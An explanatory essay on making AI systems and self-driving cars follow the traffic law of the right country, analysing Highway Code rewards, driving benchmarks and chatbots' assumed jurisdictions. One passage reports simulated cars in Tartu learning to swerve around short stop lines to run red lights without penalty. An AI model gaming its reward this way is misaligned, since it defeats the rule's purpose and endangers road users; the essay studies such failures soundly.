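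An AI system that follows the law must first work out whose law applies. For a car, it is usually the law of the place where the car is. The choice is harder when a user in Toronto asks an American company's assistant, running on a server in Ireland, to rent out a flat in Sydney. Kolt and colleagues say the choice could depend on the location of the system, its servers, its developer, the company deploying it, its user or the people it affects. They suggest that a system could use location data and contracts to choose a jurisdiction, then consult a regularly updated collection of its law. They don't settle which location should take priority when several conflict, and they call for tests of how accurately systems choose.

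Boeglin suggests that developers could tune an AI system to fit each jurisdiction's legal rules or culture, which comes close to the per-country reward model. He counts this as an advantage, since some governments doubt that American systems will reflect their values and so are already developing their own AI. But some countries embrace racial, religious or sex discrimination, and he is concerned that AI could adopt those values. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-designed system must refuse to follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and mention international human rights as a possible standard for harder cases.

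Reward models could have the same problem in a less visible form. If raters in some city gave higher scores to cars that stopped for well-dressed pedestrians than to cars that stopped for beggars, the preference would be hidden in thousands of numbers, whereas a critic can quote the text of a discriminatory statute.

### How much of a rule is in its text

Looking up the law works best if most of a rule's meaning is in its text, as Watson's definition implies. Kolt and colleagues, who advocate legal alignment, have doubts about this themselves. They note that legislators generally write laws expecting the authorities to enforce them only some of the time. A car that obeyed every traffic law could upset practices that the public and lawmakers quietly accept, such as speeding in a medical emergency. Kolt and colleagues describe the law as a minimum standard for good behaviour, to which developers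 should add other standards.

Boeglin responds to the related objection that nobody could comply with every law at once. He suggests that an AI system could concentrate on laws that carry meaningful penalties and that authorities regularly enforce, and accept some legal risk elsewhere. That is sensible, but the system would then need to know how each country enforces its rules, which statute books rarely record. If a city's police ignored rolling turns at red lights, this approach might permit such turns, although the statute plainly requires a full stop.

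A model also has to interpret the rules it is given, and it may do so in a way foreign to the country they come from. Kolt and colleagues treat choosing a jurisdiction and choosing an interpretive method as separate design decisions. A developer could pick Singapore's law, for example, and then decide whether to read it literally or according to its purpose. Legrand would object that the way Singapore's lawyers read a statute is already part of Singapore's law. DriveReg uses the same language model for all three of its cities, so it may well read Singapore's rules the way it reads those of Massachusetts. The difference in interpretation should be small for a rule about stop lines and larger for one about driving with reasonable care.

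### A left turn on red in Singapore

The table compares the assumptions using the same example in each row, a car in Singapore that has just turned left at a red light where no sign allowed it.

| Design | What it assumes all countries share | What might have gone wrong | How engineers would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model per country | driving skill | the experts rated too few junctions without the sign | collect more local ratings |
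| One model for everywhere | how good driving depends on what the car can see | the training data contained too few such junctions | add more local driving |
| Looking up the law | a way of reading rules | the search missed the rule, or the camera misread the signs | improve the search or the vision system |

Engineers could combine these designs. A pooled model could drive, a system like DriveReg could veto illegal turns, and local ratings could determine how firmly the car merges. This would use legal text for technical rules and local judgement for customs, so each would make up for the other's weaknesses. The combination would handle changes in enforcement less well. If a city's police stopped fining drivers for rolling turns, the statute would stay the same, and the ratings and driving data would reflect the new practice only after people noticed it and changed how they drove.

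## What a written traffic rule loses when it becomes a reward

Experts who rate a rolling turn in Buffalo have to choose between New York's statute and local driving habits. Engineers can avoid that choice by computing a reward directly from the rule text, without raters. If the text contained enough of the rule, the reward would not depend on anyone's driving habits. In 2026 a team of British and American researchers built such a reward from parts of Britain's Highway Code. They moved no rule between countries, so their work helps to show whether engineers can separate a rule's text from its practice even within one country.

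### From the Highway Code to a number

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that chooses throttle and steering from a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction. The model first learned to copy an expert driver, using about 20,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. The team then improved it by reinforcement learning, with a reward they computed as follows.

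1. A second model, which doesn't change during training, turns the camera image into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross.
2. A logic program uses these facts to work out which rules apply and how strict they should be.
3. The driving model proposes four actions for the scene, and a simple formula for vehicle motion predicts where each would put the car a moment later.
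4. Each rule gives each action a score of +1 if the action satisfies it, −1 if the action breaks it, and 0 if the rule doesn't apply.

There are three rules. The speed rule sets separate limits for the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and the car must stay below the lowest of them. The distance rule requires a gap of at least a basic stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, one of which is the state of the road. The priority rule covers situations where the car should give way, such as when a pedestrian is waiting to cross a road the car is turning into. An action breaks this rule if it doesn't start to slow the car.

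For an action $a$, the reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{pass}}{n}-\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of rules that apply, $s_r$ is the score on each, and $n_{pass}$ is the number the action satisfies. The last term penalizes departures from the expert's action, $a^*$.

### The price of ignoring a pedestrian

Suppose a car follows another into a side road in the rain while a pedestrian waits to cross. All three rules apply. Leaving aside the penalty for departing from the expert, an action that satisfies all three earns $(1+1+1)/3+0.05=1.05$. An action that breaks only the priority rule earns

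$$\frac{1+1-1}{3}+0.05\times\frac{2}{3}\approx0.37$$

A car that slows for the pedestrian but follows the car in front too closely also earns 0.37. The reward therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, although the priority rule comes from the Code's hierarchy of road users.

Averaging also makes the penalty for breaking a rule depend on how many other rules apply. Breaking one of $n$ applicable rules lowers the reward by $2.05/n$, so ignoring the pedestrian lowers it by 2.05 if no other rule applies but by only 0.68 in the example. The penalty is a third as large in the rain and behind another car, where the danger is probably greater.

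How much this matters depends on the training method. Dagda and colleagues compared three methods that each judge an action against the other proposals for the same scene. GRPO divides the differences between proposals by their spread, which would cancel this effect if only the rule scores counted. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division, leaves the effect in place but produced the best results. Neither method gives the pedestrian priority over the gap to the next car.

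The penalty for departing from the expert's action can outweigh the benefit of giving way to a pedestrian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert set the throttle to 0.9 and that giving way means setting it to zero. The squared difference is 0.81, so giving way gets a reward of $1.05-0.81=0.24$, while copying the expert and ignoring the pedestrian gets 0.37. If only the priority rule applied, copying the expert would get −1 and giving way would be the better choice. The best trained model slowed down in every test scene where the priority rule applied, so this conflict seems to have done little harm in those scenes.

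Another experiment suggests that averaging across objectives can make driving less safe. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights and ranked the cars' objectives from safety down to comfort. One version chose the action with the best average across objectives. Another compared actions on the most important objective first and moved to the next only when actions were about equally good. In the lightest traffic, the averaging version completed 59 percent of its runs and collided in 40 percent, while the ranked version completed 82 percent and collided in 18 percent. A conventional weighted sum completed 74 percent, so well-chosen weights recover much of the loss. Traffic law was not among the objectives, but the same reasoning applies to any set of rules of unequal importance.

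If a ranking put safety strictly first, a tiny gain in clearance would justify any delay, and the car might never move. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore ignore differences below a tolerance, which someone still has to choose.

### What a pass rate of 97.6 percent measures

The rule-based reward worked by its own measure. On about 3,600 test images, the model passed 92.9 percent of the checks after copying the expert and 97.6 percent after the best version of reinforcement learning. Despite its high score, the model that only copied the expert had a serious fault, because it never slowed down when the priority rule applied. The best version always slowed down, but it improved much less at keeping its distance. The scores imply that it left a sufficient gap in about 90 percent of the relevant images, up from 87 percent.

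The same program computed the rewards and scored the test, so the 97.6 percent measures agreement with the team's own version of the rules. A British driving examiner might mark the same actions differently. The model also did not drive during the test. The researchers only recorded which actions it would take next in scenes they had already collected.

Dagda and colleagues then retrained the best version with one rule missing from the reward each time.

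| Rule missing from the reward | Priority violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

The paper concludes that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. The last column supports this, since distance violations rose clearly only when the distance rule was missing. But in the priority column, removing the speed rule did almost as much harm as removing the priority rule itself. These two rules may overlap, because the speed rule already requires a lower speed near pedestrians, and a car that slows down for that reason also passes the priority check. It is harder to see why the distance rule should make a difference to pedestrians.

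The 6.1 percent figure may also understate the problem. The best version's score on the distance rule implies that it broke the rule in about 10 percent of the images where the rule applied, but the table gives 5.9 percent. The table probably counts violations as a share of a larger set of images. If so, the failure rate among images with somebody to give way to could be much higher than 6.1 percent.

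### "Must" and "should"

All three rules use the same scale from −1 to +1, but the provisions behind them differ in legal force. According to the Highway Code's *Introduction*, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" mark legal requirements, while "should" marks advice. Breaking a legal requirement is a criminal offence, which can lead to a fine, penalty points, disqualification or, in the most serious cases, prison. Nobody faces prosecution merely for ignoring advice, but a court may use the failure as evidence when deciding who is liable.

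Most of what Dagda and colleagues encoded is advice.

| What the reward checks | Provision | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| speed suits the conditions | Rule 125 | should |
| enough distance to the vehicle in front | Rule 126 | should |
| giving way to people crossing or waiting to cross at a junction | Rule H2 | should |
| giving way to people waiting at a zebra crossing | Rule H2 | should |
| giving way to people on a zebra crossing | Rule H2 | must |
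| slowing for pedestrians at a crossing when the car's light is red | Rule 109 | must |

A driver's legal duty at a zebra crossing begins when the pedestrian steps onto the crossing. The team's description of the check mentions only "pedestrians at zebra crossings", and failing to slow for a pedestrian scores −1 whether the person is on the crossing or still on the pavement.

The line between law and advice isn't always clear in Britain either. Rule 144, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, prohibits driving without due care and attention, and the police can treat following too closely as careless or dangerous driving. A driver who ignores the advice on distance badly enough therefore commits an offence. The Code doesn't specify the distance at which following becomes an offence, so police and courts decide, and their decisions are part of how the rule works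 in practice.

The junction rule is also fairly new. The Code's *Updates* page dates the H rules to 29 January 2022. *Changes to the Highway Code*, by the campaign group Cycling UK, reports that the main changes made that day added no new "must" rules. Many British drivers passed their test before then, so what they do at a side road may differ from the written rule.

### Where the thresholds come from

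A reward with a fixed threshold turns advice into a strict limit. Under Rule 125, drivers should slow down for bends, bad weather, darkness and people nearby, but the rule gives no speeds, and human drivers can treat the advice as a matter of degree. If an engineer sets the threshold at 20 mph for a wet road near a school, a car at 21 mph scores −1, the same as a car at 45, and a car at 19 scores no worse than a car at 10.

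Under Rule 126, drivers should leave a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least double that on wet roads, and up to ten times as much on ice. At 100 km/h these gaps are 56 metres, 111 metres and up to 556 metres. An engineer can code the first two directly as minimums, but "up to" gives a maximum and leaves the driver to judge how icy the road is. If the engineer multiplied by ten for all ice, the reward would penalise a car that left 500 metres on a lightly frosted road.

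*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reviews how other engineers have filled such gaps. One team analysed hundreds of lane changes by human drivers to decide how far a car may drift sideways before it interferes with others. Another allowed cars to exceed the speed limit by 5 percent, to match how strictly the authorities enforce it. A third worked with legal experts on the German duty to keep a "sufficient" distance, using court decisions and a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h that gives 50 metres, so a car 53 metres behind the one in front would satisfy the German rule of thumb but fall just short of the British advice.

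These teams took their numbers from drivers, police and judges, and so from how the rule works in practice. This fits Legrand's point that a rule's words supply only part of its meaning. An engineer who consults none of these people still has to pick a number, and the reward then contains the engineer's own idea of good driving. Dagda and colleagues openly describe their equations as their framework's numerical interpretation of the Code.

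Driving practice could also enter their reward through the expert that the model has to imitate. This expert was an automated program, not a British driver. It planned and followed routes through several simulated towns and reacted to red lights and to obstacles ahead. The team doesn't name any country whose driving it reflects, but they report that it sometimes broke the encoded rules. The model that had only copied it kept to a suitable speed in 44 percent of the scenes labelled as icy. Since they describe the weather in their data as clear or rainy, the vision model may have wrongly labelled some wet roads as icy.

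The reward combines advice from the British government, thresholds chosen by researchers and the behaviour of a computer program, but it contains almost nothing about how people in Britain drive.

### A red light as a line on a map

The rule to stop at a red light needs no such thresholds. If Watson's view applies to training targets, a penalty for crossing the line on red should be easy to move between countries, but even this penalty can fail to serve the rule's purpose.

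In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Copies of the same policy shared the roads and learned only from rewards, with no human driving to imitate. A car received a penalty if it touched a stop line while the light was red. On the map, each line covered only the lane leading into the junction. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

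The researchers examined 110 red-light violations from tests in CARLA and attributed about 16 percent to this trick. Most of the others arose because the training simulator and CARLA encode "stop at red" differently. In training, a car could continue without a violation if it had already passed the stop line when the light changed. CARLA counts a violation if such a car has not yet fully entered the junction.

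The problem with stop signs had a more local cause. The map of Tartu stored stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line. Give-way signs are much more common there, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a give-way line and set no penalty for driving over one. In CARLA, the cars then ran stop signs. In 62 percent of the 117 violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to, so its driving would have been correct at a give-way sign. In 14 percent, it created a dangerous situation. The shortcut was reasonable for Tartu, but the reward applied it to driving anywhere.

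A penalty for red lights can still work. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, an earlier system called Gigaflow used a very similar penalty. Its cars ran very few red lights.

### Deriving requirements from the statute book

Writing rules by hand is slow, and a full traffic code has far more than three rules. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to derive driving requirements from Chinese traffic law. They divided four laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and labelled each with the situations it covers, choosing from 227 categories such as T-junctions and work zones. Given a scene, their program finds the provisions whose conditions all hold, and the language model turns these into lists of what the car must and must not do.

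Finding the right provisions was the hard part. Without special training on the categories, the language model found nearly all those that applied to a provision but added many that didn't, for instance by classifying every provision on traffic lights as one about junctions. With that training, its combined score for completeness and accuracy rose to 0.80 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative. The lists of requirements also improved, scoring 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions in a word-by-word comparison with lists written by people, about twice as high as any other method.

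However, a word-by-word comparison is a weak test of legal meaning. Suppose the correct requirement is "give way to pedestrians on the crossing" and the program writes "give way to pedestrians waiting at the crossing". The phrases have seven and eight words and share six, so the score is $2\times6/(7+8)=0.8$. That is above the program's average, yet in Britain the first requirement is a legal duty and the second is advice.

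The method also sorts provisions into only two categories, duties and prohibitions. Jian and colleagues tell the language model to do this by looking for signal words, such as "should". That may be right for the Chinese laws, where a word translated as "should" can impose a duty, but applying the same instruction to the Highway Code would treat the advice in Rules 125 and 126 as legal duties. DriveReg, the system that looked up local rules in Boston and Singapore, avoids this mistake by separating mandatory rules from safety advice, though it still relies on a language model to tell them apart.

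### When breaking a rule is lawful

Many traffic rules have exceptions. Rule 145 of the Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency. Rule 129 forbids crossing double white lines when the nearer line is solid, but drivers may cross to reach a side road or a property, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. A reward that only penalised touching the line would teach a car to wait behind a parked lorry that the rule allows it to pass.

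Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, built an exception to a traffic rule into a reward. As they describe German law, drivers generally may not cross a solid line but may do so when something blocks their lane. The team created 1,000 simulated scenes with a blocked lane. The car normally received the full penalty for leaving its lane or the road, but near an obstacle the program cut both penalties to a tenth. Cars trained this way got past the obstacle more often than cars trained with fixed penalties, at least when they planned a whole path instead of choosing the steering moment by moment. They failed mostly because they returned to their lane too early.

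Lowering a penalty only approximates a legal exception. By the team's account, the law allows the driver to cross the line, but the reward still slightly penalizes crossing it. The reward also gives only a small penalty for leaving the road altogether, which the exception doesn't cover. The program received exact information from the simulator about when there was an obstacle ahead, whereas a real car would have to work out whether a stationary van is parked or waiting for a light. A British version would need a further condition, because drivers there may cross the line to overtake a cyclist moving at 8 mph.

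Manas and colleagues describe a design that follows the law more closely. It stores a basic rule, such as not crossing a solid line, with layers of exceptions and the conditions for each. The program can then record that a car broke the basic rule but had permission to. This works for exceptions that somebody has written down. Other exceptions depend on a general defence of necessity, which can excuse a driver who breaks a traffic rule to prevent greater harm. Applying that defence requires judging the particular case, and no list of conditions could cover every case.

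Sometimes one duty comes before another. *DriveCombo* (2026), a set of test questions about combined traffic rules, includes a scene with an ambulance. Article 53 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law requires other road users to make way for it, and the correct answer puts this duty ahead of keeping traffic flowing. A reward that averaged the two would give them equal weight. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that future systems will need more flexible ways to handle justified departures from the rules.

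### The case for rules that people can read

The best defence of explicit rules is that people can find such mistakes and correct them. Anyone who can follow Dagda and colleagues' formula can see that it gives a pedestrian no more weight than a following distance, and changing that would take a few lines of code. For example, an engineer could set the reward to −1 whenever the car breaks a "must" rule and average only the scores for advisory rules. Ignoring a pedestrian who is already on a zebra crossing would then earn −1 instead of 0.37. A lawyer could also compare the list of encoded situations with the Code and notice omissions such as Rule H3, which advises drivers not to cut across cyclists when turning. A reward model trained on expert ratings would have no such list to check.

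Explicit rules, like DriveReg's documents, are also easy to update. On 17 September 2023 the usual speed limit in built-up areas of Wales fell from 30 to 20 mph. To update a rule-based reward, engineers would change one number, and only for Wales, since the limit in England and Scotland is still 30 mph. They would also need to check another source for Northern Ireland, because GOV.UK's page for *The Highway Code* refers drivers there to separate guidance.

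Engineers can use the same rules to check a finished car, however it was trained. Jian and colleagues installed their program as a monitor in 20 self-driving systems at a national competition in China. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to someone with priority, and 85 percent crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. According to Manas and colleagues, such records could also help crash investigators establish whether the car had a lawful reason for what it did.

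A readable rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot a mistake in time. The short stop lines on the map of Tartu could be inspected from the start, but Sisask and colleagues traced the problem to them only after reviewing violations by the trained cars. The explicit penalty did at least make the cause easy to explain once they looked.

People can inspect only the part of the system written as rules. In the British reward, a neural network decides whether a person standing at the kerb is "waiting to cross". Dagda and colleagues gave it written definitions, but nobody can tell from reading the network how it applies them to a man looking at his phone. If he is waiting and the network misses it, the priority rule doesn't apply, and the car loses no reward by driving on. To correct that, engineers would probably need people to label examples, and those people would have to decide for themselves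 when a pedestrian looks ready to cross.

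## What models do when the country changes

The British reward built from the Highway Code was never applied outside Britain. Other researchers have tested whether models still interpret the rules correctly when the country changes, mostly by asking them questions about traffic or law. None of them trained a reward model for one country and then used it in another, so their results are only indirect evidence about the predictions drawn from Watson and Legrand.

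### Street scenes with no country named

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street scenes. The scenes come from public driving footage shot in China, India, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The questions don't name the country, so the model has to infer it from signs, number plates and vehicles, and then apply that country's rule.

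Perception questions are about what the picture shows, such as the meaning of a sign. Prediction questions are about what other road users will do, and planning questions are about what the car should do. Region questions are about a rule that the picture might not show, such as the standard colour of number plates.

To write the questions, Ma and colleagues first compiled a handbook of traffic rules for each country. A large model then combined the handbook with the footage and added wrong options that would be right in another country. A filter applied the rules of each of the other five countries to the same scene and dropped questions whose right option never changed, because common sense could answer them. Together with basic quality checks, this cut about 17,000 questions to 5,873. Later checks by a language model and by people removed another 820.

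Seven openly available models took the test. The table gives their accuracy on perception questions.

| Model | United States | Japan | Japan, with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64.5% | 2.0% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 81.7% | 22.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0% | 16.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.4% | 15.6% | 94.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 71.1% | 46.9% | 91.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 91.9% | 31.9% | 94.5% |
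| InternVL3-8B | 93.4% | 17.6% | 95.8% |

Random guessing among four options would give about 25 percent. Four of the models scored well below that on Japan, so they must have picked particular wrong options more often than chance.

The most likely cause is the stop sign. Many of the Japanese questions concern road signs, and Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down. In the other five countries, a triangle pointing down means give way, and the stop sign is an octagon. Ma and colleagues report that models often identified the triangle but did not connect it with the Japanese rule. A model that interprets the sign as "give way" has applied a foreign rule to a Japanese sign. But that rule could have come from any of the other five countries, so the score doesn't show that the model was applying American law.

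On planning questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better for Japan than for the United States, answering 77.5 percent correctly compared with 67.0 percent. Caution may explain some of this difference. When the researchers removed the pictures, models could still answer many planning questions correctly by choosing to slow down or yield. Those answers should be right more often in Japan, where a driver generally has to wait at a red light, than in the United States, where turning on red may be the right answer.

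The scores don't simply follow how much a model has probably read about each country either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher on Indian perception questions (90.2 percent) than on British ones (85.0 percent). It scored only 74.7 percent on China, although it comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Overall accuracy fell for five of the seven models when the researchers prompted them to identify the country, recall the local rule and describe the scene before answering. Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 58.8 to 50.5 percent. All seven models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the researchers left out commercial models, so this result may not hold for the best systems of late 2026.

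### A rule from the wrong page

Supplying the right rule helped a great deal. To test whether a model checks a rule against the scene or simply applies it, Ma and colleagues replaced the relevant rule with an irrelevant one. InternVL3-8B's accuracy fell from 88 to 63 percent on perception questions and from 61 to 40 percent on region questions. They conclude that such models treat whatever rule they receive as authoritative.

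On average, a wrong rule seems to have done the models little harm beyond taking the place of a useful one. A model given a wrong rule can lose accuracy because that rule misleads it, or only because it no longer has the right one. Comparing the wrong rule with no rule at all separates these two causes. When the scores for the four kinds of question are weighted by how common each kind is, InternVL3-8B scored about 57 percent overall both with a wrong rule and when it reasoned step by step with no rule. Gemma3-12B scored about 57 percent with a wrong rule and 59 percent without one, while Qwen3-VL-8B did better with a wrong rule (58 percent) than without one (50.5 percent).

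The test also didn't include rules from other countries. Each irrelevant rule came from another section of the same country's handbook, so a model looking at a Japanese stop sign might receive Japan's rule on headlights. That resembles looking in the wrong section of the right country's law. A legal transplant would be more like showing the model a Japanese street with the American rule that a triangle pointing down means yield. This would be easy to try because the researchers had already replaced every country name in the handbooks with "this country", so the model would have to notice from the picture that the rule didn't belong there.

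The gains from the right rule should also be discounted somewhat. InternVL3-8B scored 65.5 percent with the rule but no picture, and 61.0 percent with the picture but no rule, so the rule must often give the answer away. For example, a model given the rule that private cars in "this country" carry blue plates with white characters doesn't need to see the street to answer a question about number plates.

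Whether a system like DriveReg, which looks up local law as the car drives, can leave the model to find the right rule depends on the model. When Qwen3-VL-8B received a whole national handbook instead of one rule, its accuracy on planning questions fell from 83 to 51 percent. InternVL3-8B did slightly better with the whole handbook than with one rule.

### Yellow diamonds

Ma and colleagues also sorted about 500 wrong answers by hand, taken from InternVL3-8B and a version of it they had trained further. They recorded whether the model had misread the picture, mistaken the country, lacked the local rule or reasoned badly. The original InternVL3-8B usually failed because it lacked the local rule, which accounted for 84 percent of its sampled errors in Japan, 77 percent in India and 69 percent in China. The categories don't record what the model used in place of the missing rule.

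Some individual answers look like borrowing from a well-documented donor, as Watson's view suggests. When asked what sign warns of a school, InternVL3-8B correctly recognised Britain, India and China from the street but described a yellow diamond for all three. Britain and India use a triangle with a red border, and China uses a yellow triangle. The yellow diamond is the usual shape of an American warning sign, though Japan uses it too. The model gave the same answer for the United States, where it is also wrong, because American school signs are yellow-green pentagons. If the model was borrowing from America, it got the American sign wrong, much as Watson thought human borrowers often misread their sources.

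Other mistakes are not obviously copied from another country's rules. InternVL3-8B chose black number plates with white or silver characters for both China and the United States, which is wrong in both.

The benchmark could show whether the errors lean towards one country, which a handful of examples can't do. The filter recorded which option would be right under each of the other countries' rules. Suppose that in 300 Japanese questions, one of the three wrong options would be right under the American rule but not under any other country's, and that a model answers 150 of these questions incorrectly. If its errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, about 50 would match the American rule. If 110 did, the model would be applying American law to Japanese questions. Such a count would test Watson's prediction about donors much more directly than the accuracy scores do, but the researchers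 haven't published one.

### Training the handbook into the model

Engineers can try to train the model to remember the rule instead of supplying it with every question. Ma and colleagues do this with DriveOPD, a form of distillation in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given the handbook. Training repeats three steps.

1. The student sees a picture and a question and writes out an answer.
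2. The teacher sees the same picture and question plus the country's handbook. At each point in the student's answer, it computes how likely it would be to write each possible next word.
3. The training program adjusts the student so that its own probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The teacher never changes. The handbook it reads has "this country" in place of the country's name, so it can't help the student by simply passing on the name. Write $x$ for the picture, $q$ for the question, $r_c$ for the rules of country $c$, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to their next words. The training program minimises

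$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,q,c)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,q,r_c)\,\big\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,q)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training questions. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities $p$ and $s$ it is $\sum p\ln(p/s)$. Suppose the teacher, having read that a red triangle means stop in "this country", gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and "yield" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

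$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx1.15$$

and it falls to zero when the student also gives 0.9 and 0.1. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

DriveOPD raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy from 57.9 to 75.7 percent without any rule in the prompt, and the standard deviation of the model's six national scores fell from 12.0 to 4.5 percentage points. InternVL3-8B improved from 61.0 to 77.3 percent. It also became much better at ignoring an irrelevant rule, which now lowered its score on perception questions by only two points.

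These results have a serious weakness because the researchers trained the models on all 5,053 test questions. They argue that this is not leakage in the usual sense, since the student model never saw the correct answers. That is true, but it practised every question with a teacher that had the handbook the answers came from. The scores therefore show that a model can learn a handbook's answers to questions it has practised, but not how it would handle a new junction in Japan, let alone a seventh country.

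The results for Japan suggest that Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to read a few Japanese signs without learning much else about driving in Japan. Its accuracy on Japanese perception questions rose from 16.4 to 97.2 percent. On the region questions, which cover Japanese rules more generally, it rose only from 26.7 to 28.1 percent, barely better than guessing. InternVL3-8B improved more on the region questions, from 27.1 to 48.6 percent.

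A more informative test would hold back Japan, run DriveOPD on five other countries, and then count how many Japanese questions the model needed before it caught up. If it needed far fewer than a model without that training, that would support the idea, taken from Watson, that countries share most of their concepts and differ in a few settings, such as the meaning of a triangle pointing down.

### The handbook behind the answers

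Every correct answer in the benchmark depends on the handbook, which is not law. Ma and colleagues compiled it from Wikipedia, regional traffic descriptions published by an earlier project, and studies of driving behaviour. Its section on India allows a left turn on red unless a sign or signal prohibits it, but the list of scenarios they used alongside it gives the opposite default. A model's answer to a question about red lights in India could therefore be right according to one document and wrong according to the other.

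The paper's main example compares the right turn on red in China and the United States with the right turn in Japan, Britain and Singapore, where people drive on the left and the equivalent is a left turn. The detailed scenarios use the left turn for those three countries, so the mistake may be only in the explanation.

The handbook has one set of rules per country, and for the United States it adds only that the rules for turning on red vary by state and locality. A model would therefore get no credit for distinguishing between Buffalo and Manhattan.

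A country's practice sometimes departs from its written rules. For a driver approaching an Indian zebra crossing, the list of scenarios gives the expected action as "Yield by law; in practice slow and assert with mixed traffic." That is a fair description, but a multiple-choice question has only one correct option, so someone has to decide whether the law or the practice counts. The human reviewers saw the cited rule and the proposed answer next to each question, so they could add little independent judgement. Multiple choice also leaves out matters of degree, such as what speed a car should choose at the crossing, and none of the models was tested by driving.

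### When the question names the country

Some of the errors in unlabelled scenes might disappear if the prompt named the country. *DriveCombo*, the set of questions about combined traffic rules, does so in every prompt. It covers five countries and uses simulated scenes. The table gives average accuracy on its easiest questions, which involve a single rule.

| Country | Eight open models | Six commercial models |
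|---|---|---|
| United States | 71.4% | 86.3% |
| China | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| Britain | 70.1% | 83.6% |
| Australia | 61.8% | 79.1% |
| Japan | 63.6% | 73.9% |

Naming the country therefore doesn't close the gap. The gap looks much smaller than the 80 points between America and Japan for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the questions are different and the averages cover many models, so the comparison shows little about how much naming the country helped.

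Both groups of models did worse on Australian questions than on British ones, although people in both countries speak English and drive on the left. Language and driving side therefore don't easily explain the gap. The amount of text might, since a country with fewer people probably produces fewer web pages about its traffic law. Even the commercial models, which all come from American companies, did about as well on Chinese questions as on American ones. If the amount of text is the cause, both of those countries are probably well documented.

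The hardest questions in *DriveCombo* put traffic rules in conflict. *DriveCombo* keeps the five countries' rule books separate, but it resolves these conflicts with a single order of priority, for which it cites Chinese traffic law. This is itself a legal transplant. The order ranks making way for an emergency vehicle above obeying a traffic light. Rule 219 of the Highway Code advises British drivers to let an ambulance pass while complying with all traffic signs, so scoring by the Chinese order could mark a lawful British answer as wrong. Differences between countries on these questions are therefore poor evidence of how well models know each country's law.

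### Which country's law a chatbot assumes

Questions about law often aren't tied to a particular place, whereas a driving question is, even if the model has to infer where. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, on 60 short topics that named no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". The researchers posed each topic in English and in Mandarin, with no further instruction, with a request to be helpful and concise, and with a request to give only one answer, which produced 2,520 replies. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's legal framework each reply used, and a second person agreed on 83 percent of a sample of 150.

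The table pools all seven models for two of the instructions.

| Instruction | Language | US framework | Chinese framework | Another country, several, or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 72.9% |
| none | Mandarin | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.1% |
| only one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 24.8% |
| only one answer | Mandarin | 2.4% | 53.3% | 44.3% |

In English, the models mostly compared countries or stayed general. When the instruction discouraged this, about three quarters of the replies assumed American law. In Mandarin, about half the replies assumed Chinese law, whether or not the instruction pushed for a single answer. Within each language, all seven models leaned the same way.

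The developer's home country mattered much less than the language of the question. When asked in English for only one answer, the Chinese developers' models assumed American law in 81 percent of replies, compared with 70 percent for the American developers' models. An engineer in Beijing who builds on such a model could therefore import American rules even with no American colleagues.

None of these replies is an error in itself, because the prompts don't establish which country's rules apply. The American rules on unemployment insurance are useful to an American who asks about it in English, but not to someone in Toronto who asks the same question. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants correcting AI-generated guidance that had applied US tax rules to Canadians. They recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is, or at least state at the start which country's rules it is describing.

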